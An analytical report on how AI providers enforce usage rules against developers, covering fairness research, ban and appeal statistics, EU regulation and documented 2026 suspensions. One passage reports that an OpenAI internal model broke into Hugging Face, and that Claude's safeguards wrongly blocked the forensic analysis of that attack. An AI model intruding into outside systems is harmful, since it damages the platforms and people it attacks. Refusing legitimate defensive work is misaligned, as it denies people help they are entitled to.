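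Jhaver and colleagues surveyed Reddit users whose posts had been removed, and many complained that similar posts had stayed up. Users who had read the rules before posting were less likely to consider the removal fair (a beta of −0.31). Some found the rules too subjective, and others insisted that they had followed them. People who have read the rules are also more likely to notice when moderators do not apply them. Publishing clearer rules could therefore increase resentment if enforcement stays uneven.

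Apart from the Twitter item, the studies provide little evidence about how unequal treatment affects later violations. The Facebook trial changed what users knew about the rules, and the Nextdoor trials changed what users saw. Roblox did enforce its rules unevenly, giving different penalties for similar violations. But players presumably did not know that others had received shorter suspensions, so the trials measured the effect of a longer penalty rather than the reaction to an unfair one.

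Platforms can treat users equally and still use graduated sanctions, which moderation professionals interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) preferred to punishing every offender alike. The 200 American users shown hypothetical moderation cases in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) also distinguished between offences. They considered a ban more just than a warning for posts linked to terrorism, but saw no difference between the two for racist or sexist abuse.

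Researchers could easily adapt that experiment by telling half the participants that someone else had posted the same thing and kept their account. The results would show whether unequal treatment bothers people, but not whether it makes them break rules.

### The trial a provider would need

To find out whether uneven enforcement increases violations, a provider would have to separately vary whether it treats developers equally and whether it explains its decisions. It could start with developers who received a warning, a temporary limit or a short suspension for violations that staff had confirmed. Permanently banned developers would be unsuitable because they cannot reoffend on the same account.

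The provider would randomly assign half of these developers to its current notice and half to one that named the rule and showed the flagged requests. Separately, it would randomly assign half to its current discretionary penalties and half to a fixed scale based on the violation and the developer's record. It would truthfully tell developers on the fixed scale that others on it received the same penalty for the same conduct and record, because they could not react to equal treatment they did not know about. The provider would not have to treat anyone worse than it does now.

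The number of developers needed depends on how small an effect the provider wants to detect. A standard approximation for each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the recidivism rates in the two groups. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 22% to 20%, roughly what the Twitter survey would predict from a one-point rise in perceived fairness, the formula gives about 6,500 accounts in each group. Smaller effects require many more.

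| Fall in recidivism | Accounts in each group |
|---|---|
| 22% to 18% | 1,600 |
| 22% to 20% | 6,500 |
| 22% to 21% | 26,500 |
| 2% to 1.8% | 73,000 |

If only 2% of sanctioned developers later commit a serious harm violation, as in the last row, a trial that can detect a modest change in unauthorised resale will probably miss a proportionally similar change in fraud or cyberattacks. The provider should therefore count the two kinds of violation separately.

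Each developer would take part in both comparisons, so 13,000 developers could be enough to answer both questions. Testing whether explanations work better when penalties are equal would take about four times as many developers to detect an effect of the same size. The provider should also assign whole organisations rather than individual accounts, because otherwise one company might receive two different notices.

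The provider would have to look for violations equally hard in every group, preferably by having staff review random samples of traffic without knowing which notice each developer had received. It would also need to search for replacement accounts and record departures separately, so that developers who left were not counted as reformed.

Even this trial would miss contagion among developers who had never received a sanction. To detect that, the provider would have to make enforcement consistent in some markets, such as companion chatbots, and compare them with the others. Developers in the same market influence each other, so the comparison's statistical power would depend more on the number of markets than on the number of developers, and a provider may not have enough markets.

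### How sanctioned API developers differ from people posting messages

API developers usually have more money at stake than social media users, so they may care less about the process and more about the result. On Twitter, whether users agreed with the decision had no direct link to recidivism once the model included perceived fairness. A company that loses $50,000 to a wrongful suspension would probably care more about the decision itself. Katsaros and colleagues note that people focus more on outcomes when they deal with outsiders than with members of their own community, and a provider is mostly an outsider to its customers.

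Many developers are organisations. One in ten Twitter respondents said they posted the offending tweet because they lost their temper, whereas a company that resells access has usually planned to do so. The employee who reads the notice may have had no part in the violation and may need a manager's approval to fix the problem. If one of the company's customers broke the rule, a clear explanation will help only if the company can identify that customer and is willing to act. Developers may therefore improve more slowly than individuals after a good explanation, but a company that does act can stop violations by thousands of users at once.

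The penalties also differ, since most of the social media users in these studies lost a post but could keep using the platform, while a provider may cut off an entire organisation. The nearest comparison comes from the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. When one server blocks another, every account on the blocked server loses contact with it, including accounts that did nothing wrong. *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024) compared affected accounts with similar ones elsewhere and detected no change in how toxic their posts were.

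However, those users kept their accounts and could still talk to people on other servers, whereas a suspended organisation loses all access to the provider's models.

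## What providers' figures on bans and appeals show

No AI provider is known to have run such a trial on its API developers. The nearest public evidence is Anthropic's half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans, which go back to July 2024.

### Anthropic's totals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The percentages in the last three columns of the table are approximate, partly because they are calculated from rounded totals and partly because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

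| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals as share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned bans as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

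Anthropic gives no reason for the eightfold rise in bans in 2026. The totals may not all cover the same kinds of violations. In its first report and its figures for early 2025, Anthropic listed only usage policy violations as grounds for enforcement. It added violations of its terms of service and its rules on unsupported countries when it published the figures for late 2025. But bans only doubled in that period, so the new wording cannot by itself explain the 2026 rise.

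Child abuse material accounts for very little of the rise. Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, and even if each led to a separate ban, those bans would make up 0.13% of the total.

A wave of fake accounts is a more likely cause, but it does not fit the figures perfectly. People who create accounts in bulk usually abandon banned ones, so a surge in bans on such accounts should have lowered the ratio of appeals to bans, but the ratio hardly changed. Either the surge also included many real customers, or the people behind the fake accounts appealed more than expected.

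The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes while issuing 63,000 bans a day, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The mix of violations could also have shifted toward ones that are easier to disprove. For example, a customer wrongly identified as being in an unsupported country may find it easier to prove the mistake than one wrongly accused of fraud.

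### Why these percentages are not error rates

If the 11% success rate applied to every ban, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts in six months. If it made only the mistakes that it later corrected, it would have wrongly banned 42,000. The number of wrongful bans depends on two things that nobody outside the company knows:

W = O / (a × s)

where W is the number of wrongful bans, O is the number of overturned bans, a is the share of wrongly banned customers who appeal, and s is the share of their appeals that succeed. The table shows what different guesses about a and s would imply for the first half of 2026.

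| Wrongly banned customers who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 50% | 168,000 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million | 10.5% |

As the last row shows, if reviewers catch every mistake, reaching 1.2 million requires innocent customers to appeal no more often than everyone else, fraudsters included. That seems unlikely, since an innocent customer has more to say in an appeal and often more to lose. The first row is also unlikely, because some wrongly banned people miss the email, expect their appeal to fail or switch to a competitor, and reviewers may uphold a mistake if they rely on the same misleading evidence the classifier used.

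Even 42,000 isn't a strict minimum, because the formula counts every overturned ban as a mistake. A provider may also reinstate a customer who broke a rule and has since fixed the problem.

The figures are even less informative about API developers, because Anthropic does not separate them from people who use its chat app. Suppose that 10,000 of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to API developers. If half of those bans were wrongful, the wrongful ones would make up 0.04% of all bans, too few to noticeably change Anthropic's totals. Developers with a product at stake probably also appeal more often than chat users, which is another reason not to apply the overall percentages to them. The totals count only bans, not the warnings and temporary limits that a developer is likely to receive first.

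Such figures are also hard to use in the deterrence formula, which needs p_c, the chance that a developer who follows the rules gets suspended anyway. Calculating p_c requires knowing how many developers follow the rules. The share of bans that are wrongful can fall just because a provider catches more fraudsters, even if p_c stays the same. If a provider with 200,000 compliant API developers wrongly suspends 1,000 of them a year, each faces a 0.5% risk. If the provider also bans 1,000 fraudsters, half of its bans are wrongful. If it bans a million fraudsters instead, only about 0.1% of its bans are wrongful, but each compliant developer still faces a 0.5% risk.

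### What other providers disclose

OpenAI publishes less about bans than Anthropic does. The figures for the first half of 2026 in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests for user data and 126,597 child-safety reports, but include no overall total for bans or appeals. In its threat reports, OpenAI counts networks of offenders instead of accounts. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, count over 40 networks since February 2024, but a network can contain a few accounts or many.

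OpenAI also reports on enforcement in the European Union, as the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the data covers ChatGPT, its search feature, custom chatbots, the Sora video generator and the forum where developers ask for help, but the letter does not list the API. The report would therefore include the removal of a developer's forum post but not the deactivation of a developer's API account.

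OpenAI's European figures are also easy to misread because OpenAI records warnings under the heading for suspensions and counts both actions when it takes two over one piece of content. Its "suspensions" therefore aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's bans, which mean the loss of an account.

The DSA also requires companies to report how accurate their automated moderation is. In its 2024 report, OpenAI wrote that staff typically review violations that can lead to an account being terminated, and that experts check the staff's work. It cited a 42% improvement in one of its classifiers on an internal test but gave no error rate for terminations.

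Google's reports cover a much wider range of services, and Google does not appear to publish separate totals for bans or appeals on the Gemini API. Its *EU DSA Report* describes using both automated technology and trained reviewers across the company's products.

Large social media and search platforms report far higher success rates on appeal than Anthropic does. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally since the DSA took effect. *DSA appeals*, Maynard's personal analysis of reports for the second half of 2025, gives a rate of 39.1%, counting partial reversals.

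Those percentages do not show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes. Most of the decisions probably concerned single posts or adverts, and people who run a real account have a reason to contest such decisions. Maynard also warns that platforms differ in how they define a complaint and that a few companies dominate the total. Google Search alone had 17.8 million complaints with no stated outcome, and the 39.1% excludes them.

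An outside reviewer could in principle provide a better check than a company's own appeals staff. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. However, they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, from users who cared enough to pursue them. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, also found suspensions particularly hard to check. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content needed to review the decision. An API developer might be better placed in such a dispute, because it can keep its own record of what it sent to the model.

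### Whether the Digital Services Act covers model APIs

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies that host users' content to give specific reasons when they remove that content or suspend an account over it. Article 20 adds a right of appeal, which Automattic's *EU Number of Appeals* describes as covering decisions that affect users' content or accounts. Companies cannot use software alone to decide these appeals.

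The DSA's right of appeal applies to online platforms, defined as services that store users' content and spread it to the public. A model API normally returns its answer only to the customer that asked, so it does not fit that definition well. The duty to give reasons applies more widely, to any hosting service. An API feature that stores a developer's files might qualify, but processing a request and returning text is harder to describe as hosting.

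Anthropic and OpenAI interpret the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) narrowly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and OpenAI leaves out its API. Regulators could interpret the law differently. Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman said language models could fall under the DSA, depending on the case.

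The Commission was then considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a very large search engine, after OpenAI reported more than 45 million users in the EU. The classification would bring stricter duties for ChatGPT's search service, but it would not obviously help a company that uses the same model through the API. Anthropic puts its own European user numbers well below the 45 million threshold.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), API developers can owe their customers duties that the AI provider does not owe the developers. For example, a developer might run a site where people publish chatbot characters for others to use. If the developer removes someone's character, it must explain why, whatever its size. It must also hear an appeal unless it is small enough to be exempt. If the provider suspends the developer's API account, the developer may have no right under the DSA to an explanation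 or an appeal.

OpenAI says it "may" notify users with details and reasons when it takes action against them. For API developers, this is company policy, which OpenAI can change.

### Platform-to-business rules and the plan to repeal them

A second EU law, the platform-to-business regulation of 2019, fits business customers better. It protects companies that reach consumers through online marketplaces and app stores. A platform must state in its terms when it may suspend a business, give reasons when it does, and normally give 30 days' notice before ending service entirely. In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands argue that notice lets a business prepare or challenge the decision before it loses access. The regulation also requires an internal complaints system that covers more than the DSA's, including technical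 problems and the platform's breaches of the regulation.

Its Article 7, which bears directly on uneven enforcement, requires platforms to disclose how they treat their own products, or businesses they control, differently from the other businesses that use the platform. An AI provider that sells a coding assistant while supplying its model to rival coding assistants is in a similar position.

However, the regulation almost certainly does not cover a plain model API. It applies to search engines and to "online intermediation services", which help businesses and consumers deal with each other directly. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, reads the definition as requiring the platform to have a contract with both sides, and argues that AI shopping agents may therefore fall outside it. The case for excluding APIs is stronger, because when a student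 subscribes to a study assistant built on OpenAI's API through its maker's website, OpenAI does not introduce the two, and the student needs no contract with OpenAI. The regulation could cover a store inside ChatGPT where businesses sold services to users.

Amazon's European sellers and the makers of apps in Google's store therefore have a right to notice of a ban and the reasons for it, while API developers have that right only if their contracts grant it.

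The regulation is still in force, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the reason was that the DSA had made some of its provisions redundant. The proposal would keep the articles on suspensions and complaints until the end of 2032. The four governments objected that even this would leave businesses, especially small ones, with too little protection.

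National governments then moved towards keeping more of the regulation. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, proposed amending it instead of repealing it. The articles on terms and conditions, search rankings, differentiated treatment and enforcement would stay indefinitely, but the article on suspensions would not. By June, the compromise also included a review of the remaining articles every three years, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

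EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on October 21, 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to have one in February 2027. Model APIs fall outside the regulation's main definition, so the outcome will matter more to marketplace sellers than to API developers.

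A freelance developer who lost their livelihood to an automated ban could also try to rely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such a decision because a contract requires it, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. Companies cannot use this rule because the GDPR protects only people. The Council's April compromise would keep the rule's basic structure.

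### Figures that would reveal uneven enforcement

A provider could overturn every wrongful ban and still enforce its rules unevenly. The invented figures below describe API developers caught reselling access for the first time, and staff have confirmed every case.

| Outcome | Small developers | Large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | 400 | 5 |
| Warned | 500 | 25 |
| No action | 100 | 20 |
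| Total | 1,000 | 50 |

The provider suspended 40% of the small developers and 10% of the large customers for the same violation. A report in Anthropic's current format would not show this difference, because it would add the 405 suspensions to a total for all customers, if it counted them at all. The appeals figures would not show it either, because no suspension was a mistake and a fair reviewer would uphold them all.

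To reveal a difference in how it treats large and small customers, the provider would have to publish the number of confirmed violations, including those it did not punish, by rule and customer size. Even then, the difference might have a good explanation, since large customers may have identified and blocked the end users responsible, giving the provider less reason to suspend the whole account. Comparing only developers with similar records and safeguards would help account for this.

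The counts would also depend on how closely the provider watched each group, so it would again need to check random samples of traffic. It could estimate wrongful suspensions much better than appeals do by having staff who did not know the original decisions review a random sample of suspended accounts.

The harm from a wrongful suspension also depends on how long the provider takes to decide the appeal. A company that regains access within an hour may lose a few sales, but one that waits a month may lose its customers. If large companies typically waited an hour and small ones a month, the small ones would suffer much more harm even if the provider corrected every mistake. Anthropic does not publish decision times with its totals.

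None of these figures would show whether uneven enforcement makes developers more willing to break the rules. That would require comparing how often developers reoffend in groups that the provider treated differently. Anthropic's totals do not separate first bans from repeat ones, so one fraudster banned 50 times could account for 50 of the 11.4 million.

Providers have some reason to be cautious, because detailed figures might help offenders work out which violations go unnoticed, and a category with only three large customers could reveal who they are. Grouping customers into broad size bands and delaying publication by six months would reduce both risks. Platforms covered by the DSA already submit the reasons for individual moderation decisions to a public database, so reporting in that much detail is possible. But that database records only the restrictions that platforms impose, so a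 similar one for AI providers would leave out the 20 large customers in the example who broke the rule and faced no penalty.

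## Documented suspensions and access limits among AI developers

Ban totals don't show what happened to individual customers, but several suspensions became public in 2026 because the customers posted about them and journalists reported on the posts. Most of these customers lost a subscription or staff accounts rather than an API account supporting a product, so the cases are better evidence of how providers enforce their rules than of how API developers react.

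| Case in 2026 | What the customer lost | Reason the provider gave | Time to restoration | What the customer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Access to a coding app, and in some accounts more | Use of third-party agent tools | Three days to two weeks, in users' posts | Some removed the tools, others left |
| Anthropic, April (Peter Steinberger) | A Claude account | "Suspicious" activity | Hours | Complained publicly |
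| Anthropic, April (Belo) | More than 60 staff accounts | Unspecified policy violation | About 15 hours | Warned others not to rely on one provider |
| OpenAI, October (log4j) | An account with about $500 of credit | "Cyber abuse" | 11 days | Complained, then announced the apology |
| OpenAI, November | Subscriptions, team accounts and free API accounts | No specific reason | Unknown | Appealed and complained |
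| Google, November (Noah) | An entire secondary Google account | A mistake by anti-hijacking systems | Within a day | Announced the restoration |

### Three providers and the same agent tools

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on someone's computer. Its users connect it to a model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or another company. They can pay for each request through an API or use a flat-fee subscription, which is cheaper if the agent runs all day. For example, if an agent's requests would cost $900 a month at API prices, an owner who uses a $250 subscription instead saves $650 at the provider's expense.

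In February 2026, Google cut off subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding app. The first wave of complaints came on February 12–14, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, blamed a massive increase in "malicious usage" that had slowed the service for others, according to VentureBeat. Mohan acknowledged that some users had not known this broke the rules and promised them a way to regain access.

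"Malicious" was a harsh word for breaking an access rule, and many of the users seem to have been careless. One subscriber wrote in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that OpenClaw had silently fallen back on the Antigravity login by default. A user in another thread, *WARNING*, complained that Google's Gemini model had recommended the prohibited software. Google's staff quoted a clause that bans OpenClaw by name, but one user doubted that the clause had been there from the start.

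Google and its customers also disagreed about how much access users had lost. Mohan said that Google had blocked access only to Antigravity, but PiunikaWeb found users who reported losing Google's command-line tool as well. It also found one user who posted an email notifying them that Google had disabled their whole account. That email did not mention OpenClaw, so Google may have disabled the account for another reason.

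On February 27 Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. It kept the rule but promised clear steps for getting an account back, according to the announcement quoted in *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026). Google's FAQ advises people who want to use an outside coding agent with Gemini to get an API key. API developers who paid for each request could therefore openly do what Google had restricted subscribers for doing.

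Anthropic had also restricted these tools. VentureBeat reports that early in 2026 Anthropic began identifying the software behind each request so that it could lock outside tools out of Claude Code subscriptions. According to DeepakNess, it banned some users and then backed down. However, Business Today (2026) quotes Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, as saying in February that Anthropic "pings me and is nice about issues", whereas Google "just... bans".

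In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use OpenClaw without paying extra, and Steinberger tried unsuccessfully to get the decision reversed, according to heise online's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*. Anthropic said it had not designed subscriptions for agents that run continuously. Steinberger suspected a commercial motive because Anthropic had recently added similar features to its own agent. By mid-May, Anthropic had allowed OpenClaw again, but subscribers had to pay for such tools from a separate allowance of credits (VentureBeat, 2026).

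OpenAI had good reason to be more welcoming because it hired Steinberger in February. One customer who had lost access to Google's tools wrote in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* that they would use an OpenAI subscription with OpenClaw instead. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes Anthropic's limits as a chance for OpenAI to attract heavy users to its coding agent, Codex.

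This is the clearest documented case of uneven enforcement between providers. In late February, someone who ran OpenClaw on subscriptions from all three companies could have lost access at Google, broken Anthropic's terms without penalty and kept using it through OpenAI. The companies had different amounts of spare computing capacity and different commercial interests in OpenClaw's success, so the differences in enforcement do not show that any of them acted in bad faith. But these differences did make it easy for customers to switch providers instead of breaking the rule.

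Metering an agent's use, as Anthropic does with its credits, can also reduce violations without catching anyone, because it removes most of the gain from a violation. Suspensions affect a different part of the deterrence formula, the chance of a penalty. If the owner in the example had to pay for everything beyond a small allowance, most of the $650 saving would disappear, along with the reason to hide the agent from the provider.

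### Suspensions that providers reversed

Shortly after Anthropic changed its rules in April, it suspended Steinberger's account for "suspicious" activity. According to dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*, he regained access a few hours after his post about the suspension spread widely. An Anthropic engineer replied to the post that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw. Steinberger said he had followed the new rule by paying through the API, and had used Claude only to check that OpenClaw updates would not cause problems for its users.

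Some commenters suspected that Anthropic was punishing an OpenAI employee, but the only evidence for that is the timing. The suspension could still have weakened deterrence, because a developer who learns that someone moved to the API as instructed and lost access anyway has less reason to pay API prices.

On April 17 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology company whose staff used more than 60 Claude accounts. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice Belo received. According to the notice, automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" and Anthropic's team had then reviewed them, but the notice did not name a rule. Pato Molina, one of Belo's executives, said the company had no idea what it had done and could appeal only by filling out a Google form.

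Anthropic restored the accounts after about 15 hours, during which Belo's staff could not access their conversation histories or Claude's connections to their other software. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) notes that nobody outside Anthropic knows whether publicity prompted the restoration. Molina wrote that the suspension had apparently been a false positive. If so, human review did not prevent the mistake. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* also treats the suspension as a malfunction, but it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and adds no independent evidence.

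OpenAI took longer to correct a ban it mistakenly imposed in October. It closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse" two days after log4j published work reverse-engineering a 2025 Samsung television, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The account held about $500 of credit. On November 3, 11 days after log4j reported the ban, OpenAI emailed to apologise for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account.

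Reverse Engineer Anything, a tool that connects Claude Code and Codex to software for taking programs apart, had become popular with people who wanted to revive abandoned gadgets or remove advertising from their televisions. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, found several users who had received warnings or restrictions from OpenAI. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, called the blocks "mostly accidental", blamed "difficult decision boundaries", and said OpenAI had no rule against reverse engineering with Codex.

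OpenAI users could lose their accounts over a false alarm about reverse engineering, while Anthropic users usually got a weaker answer. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, Anthropic also has no formal ban on reverse engineering. If its classifiers flag a request to one of its newest models as a cybersecurity matter, Claude Code reruns the request on an older model and keeps using that model until the user switches back. Judging by these penalties, OpenAI seems to be the stricter company, although 新智元 presents it as the more open one because Claude Code had started refusing some reverse-engineering tasks.

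The last of these cases did not involve a usage policy. On November 28, a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled a secondary account while he was completing an identity check for Antigravity. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google restored the account within a day. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and attributed it to systems that look for hijacked accounts.

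Google added that it normally warns customers who misuse Gemini or Antigravity, then disables only the service they misused. The February suspensions do not fit that description well, since users complained that they got no warning. Google's enforcement policy for the Gemini API also still allows the company to extend an account closure to other Google services.

Lando's distinction between mistakes about conduct and mistakes about identity separates the log4j and Noah cases. OpenAI misjudged what log4j was doing, so other customers could conclude that lawful security work is almost as risky as an attack. Google's anti-hijacking system could have locked Noah out whether or not he followed Gemini's rules, so the mistake should not have given developers less reason to follow them. However, many developers took Noah's post as proof that they could lose their email by subscribing to Gemini. Their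 behaviour depends on what they believe, and Google's explanation came two days later.

### OpenAI's November deactivations

On November 7 and 8, many OpenAI customers reported losing their accounts without an email or other warning. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the reports as unverified. The reports mention API accounts, but only free ones.

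机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese report, lists the kinds of account that users mentioned most. Some were used to sell or split free API credits, share seats on a team plan, or run software that turns a Codex subscription into an API for other people. Others had student discounts or subscriptions bought at the lower prices OpenAI charges in countries such as Turkey and Egypt. But some people said they had used their accounts only for themselves, in one case just to read academic papers on the free plan.

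If most of the accounts on the list broke any rules, they would have been commercial or access rules rather than rules against harmful use. In early November, OpenAI had begun limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, and its new usage policies were due to take effect on November 20. A crackdown on resale and account sharing is therefore a plausible explanation. 机器之心 labels this explanation as speculation, as it does rumours that OpenAI was freeing up computing capacity before releasing a new model.

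OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not discuss individual accounts on a public forum and told people to use the appeal form. According to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), OpenAI did not say why it suspended the accounts or how many it suspended. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) reports that several users said OpenAI rejected their appeals within minutes. Rejections that fast suggest that software decided the appeals, but the violations could also have been obvious.

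These reports cannot show whether OpenAI enforced its rules unevenly, because they leave out any resellers it missed. If OpenAI did close the accounts of resellers and ordinary users alike, ordinary users would have less reason to comply, since following the rules offered them little protection, while resellers would have more, having learned that OpenAI was enforcing rules they may have thought it ignored.

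### Changes to usage limits

Providers also give customers less access than they expected without accusing them of anything. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic throttled Claude Code in 2025, saying some subscribers were abusing the service by running it around the clock. In spring 2026, Anthropic capped use at peak hours. It told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*).

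Customers found it hard to tell whether a provider had tightened a limit or the product had a fault. A bug that Anthropic introduced on March 26 made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning, which caused subscribers to reach their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame for the tool's poor performance. In April it admitted to three engineering mistakes and reset every subscriber's limits. The API was unaffected, so API developers had less reason than subscribers to feel cheated.

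Some subscribers said they had cancelled, but there is little evidence that such limits lead people to share accounts or open extra ones. The closest example is in *Appeal*, a post on Google's forum. A subscriber whose access Google had restored in three days lost it again, and blamed an add-on called Antigravity Quota that automatically sent messages to trigger early resets of the usage allowance. The subscriber said this was unintentional, but such a feature has little use for people who aren't hindered by a limit.

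OpenAI's cap on paid accounts per device or card suggests that some customers held several accounts. They may have wanted a larger usage allowance or planned to resell the accounts. To show that usage limits led customers to open extra accounts, OpenAI would need to find that customers who reached a limit were more likely to open another account than similar customers who stopped just short of it.

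Anthropic may already have the data for a better test. In April, it showed about 2% of new sign-ups that Claude Code was unavailable on its $20 plan. If it chose those people at random, it could compare their later rate of account sharing with that of other new users, although some of the 2% would have bought a more expensive plan or gone to a competitor instead.

### Why providers treat customers differently

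A provider often cannot tell from a request what the customer intends, because customers with different aims could send identical requests. For example, someone extracting the software from a television may own the television and want to remove advertising, or may be looking for a way into other people's homes.

新智元 reports that after one of OpenAI's internal models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude. Claude's safeguards mistook records of the attack for an attack and blocked much of the work. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and used it to reconstruct about 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

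Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose 100,000 customers analyse software and 100 of them are attackers. A classifier that flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else will flag 90 attackers and 999 innocent customers, so only 8% of the people it flags will be attackers.

Checking who the customers are can raise the share of flagged customers who are attackers. If the provider verifies 80% of the innocent customers and exempts them, the classifier will flag only about 200 innocent customers along with the 90 attackers, and the attackers' share rises to 31%. These figures are invented and assume that no attacker passes the check, but they show why a provider might reasonably allow a security firm to do what it forbids an anonymous customer to do. The same logic applies to biology, the other main subject that Anthropic's classifiers look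 for.

Verification is unfair in its own way, because all 200 innocent people still flagged are unverified. Hobbyists and new companies are probably overrepresented among them, since they have fewer credentials to show. Verification may also fail to protect verified people. VPNLab.io reports that one of the customers who lost an account in November belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists.

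A provider can also restrict a dangerous model to a few customers it trusts. In April Anthropic limited Mythos, then its newest model, to a select group of large firms, saying that the model's cyber capabilities posed security risks. Nolan notes that the company was also widely suspected of running short of computing power, and both reasons could have been true. A small security firm that saw larger rivals get Mythos first would have had trouble knowing whether the limit was a safety measure or favouritism towards big customers.

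OpenAI lists failure to complete a required identity check among its reasons for suspending accounts, according to 每经网, so two customers who use a model in the same way may be treated differently because only one has suitable documents. OpenAI and Anthropic also negotiate exceptions for certain partners and governments. These are harder to defend to other developers because providers do not publish them. An exception is easier to defend if the customer accepts extra duties in return, such as monitoring its own users or submitting to audits.

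Uniform enforcement is not always fairer. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, Constantin (2026) reports developers' complaints that the restriction covers commissioned work and has no exemptions. If so, a studio with the game owner's permission gets the same refusal as someone who plans to sell an unauthorized copy. Exempting licensed work would make enforcement look less uniform but match it better to what people are doing.

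Providers can also justify saying little about why they suspended someone. If Anthropic had told Belo exactly which signals led to its ban, fraudsters could have learned what to avoid. That is a good reason to keep detection methods secret but a weak one for not naming the rule. Belo could say only that it did not know what it had done. OpenAI named the rule when it banned log4j, so he could specifically deny ever using its models to find malicious vulnerabilities or write attack code.

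### Complaints, departures and rule-breaking

Almost none of the documented reactions involved breaking a rule in protest. Steinberger said he would remove OpenClaw's support for Google. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a subscriber describes uninstalling the prohibited tools and submitting the appeal form several times without a reply. Koebler reports that people who reverse-engineer devices were moving to models they could run themselves, where no company could disable their accounts.

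Developers who had not lost anything also reacted to Noah's suspension. The programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered using a Google model again, and others suggested opening a separate "burner" account before trying Gemini. A burner account could help someone evade a ban, but these developers wanted one as a precaution against losing their email and photos to a mistake, so it would be wrong to count their extra accounts as misconduct.

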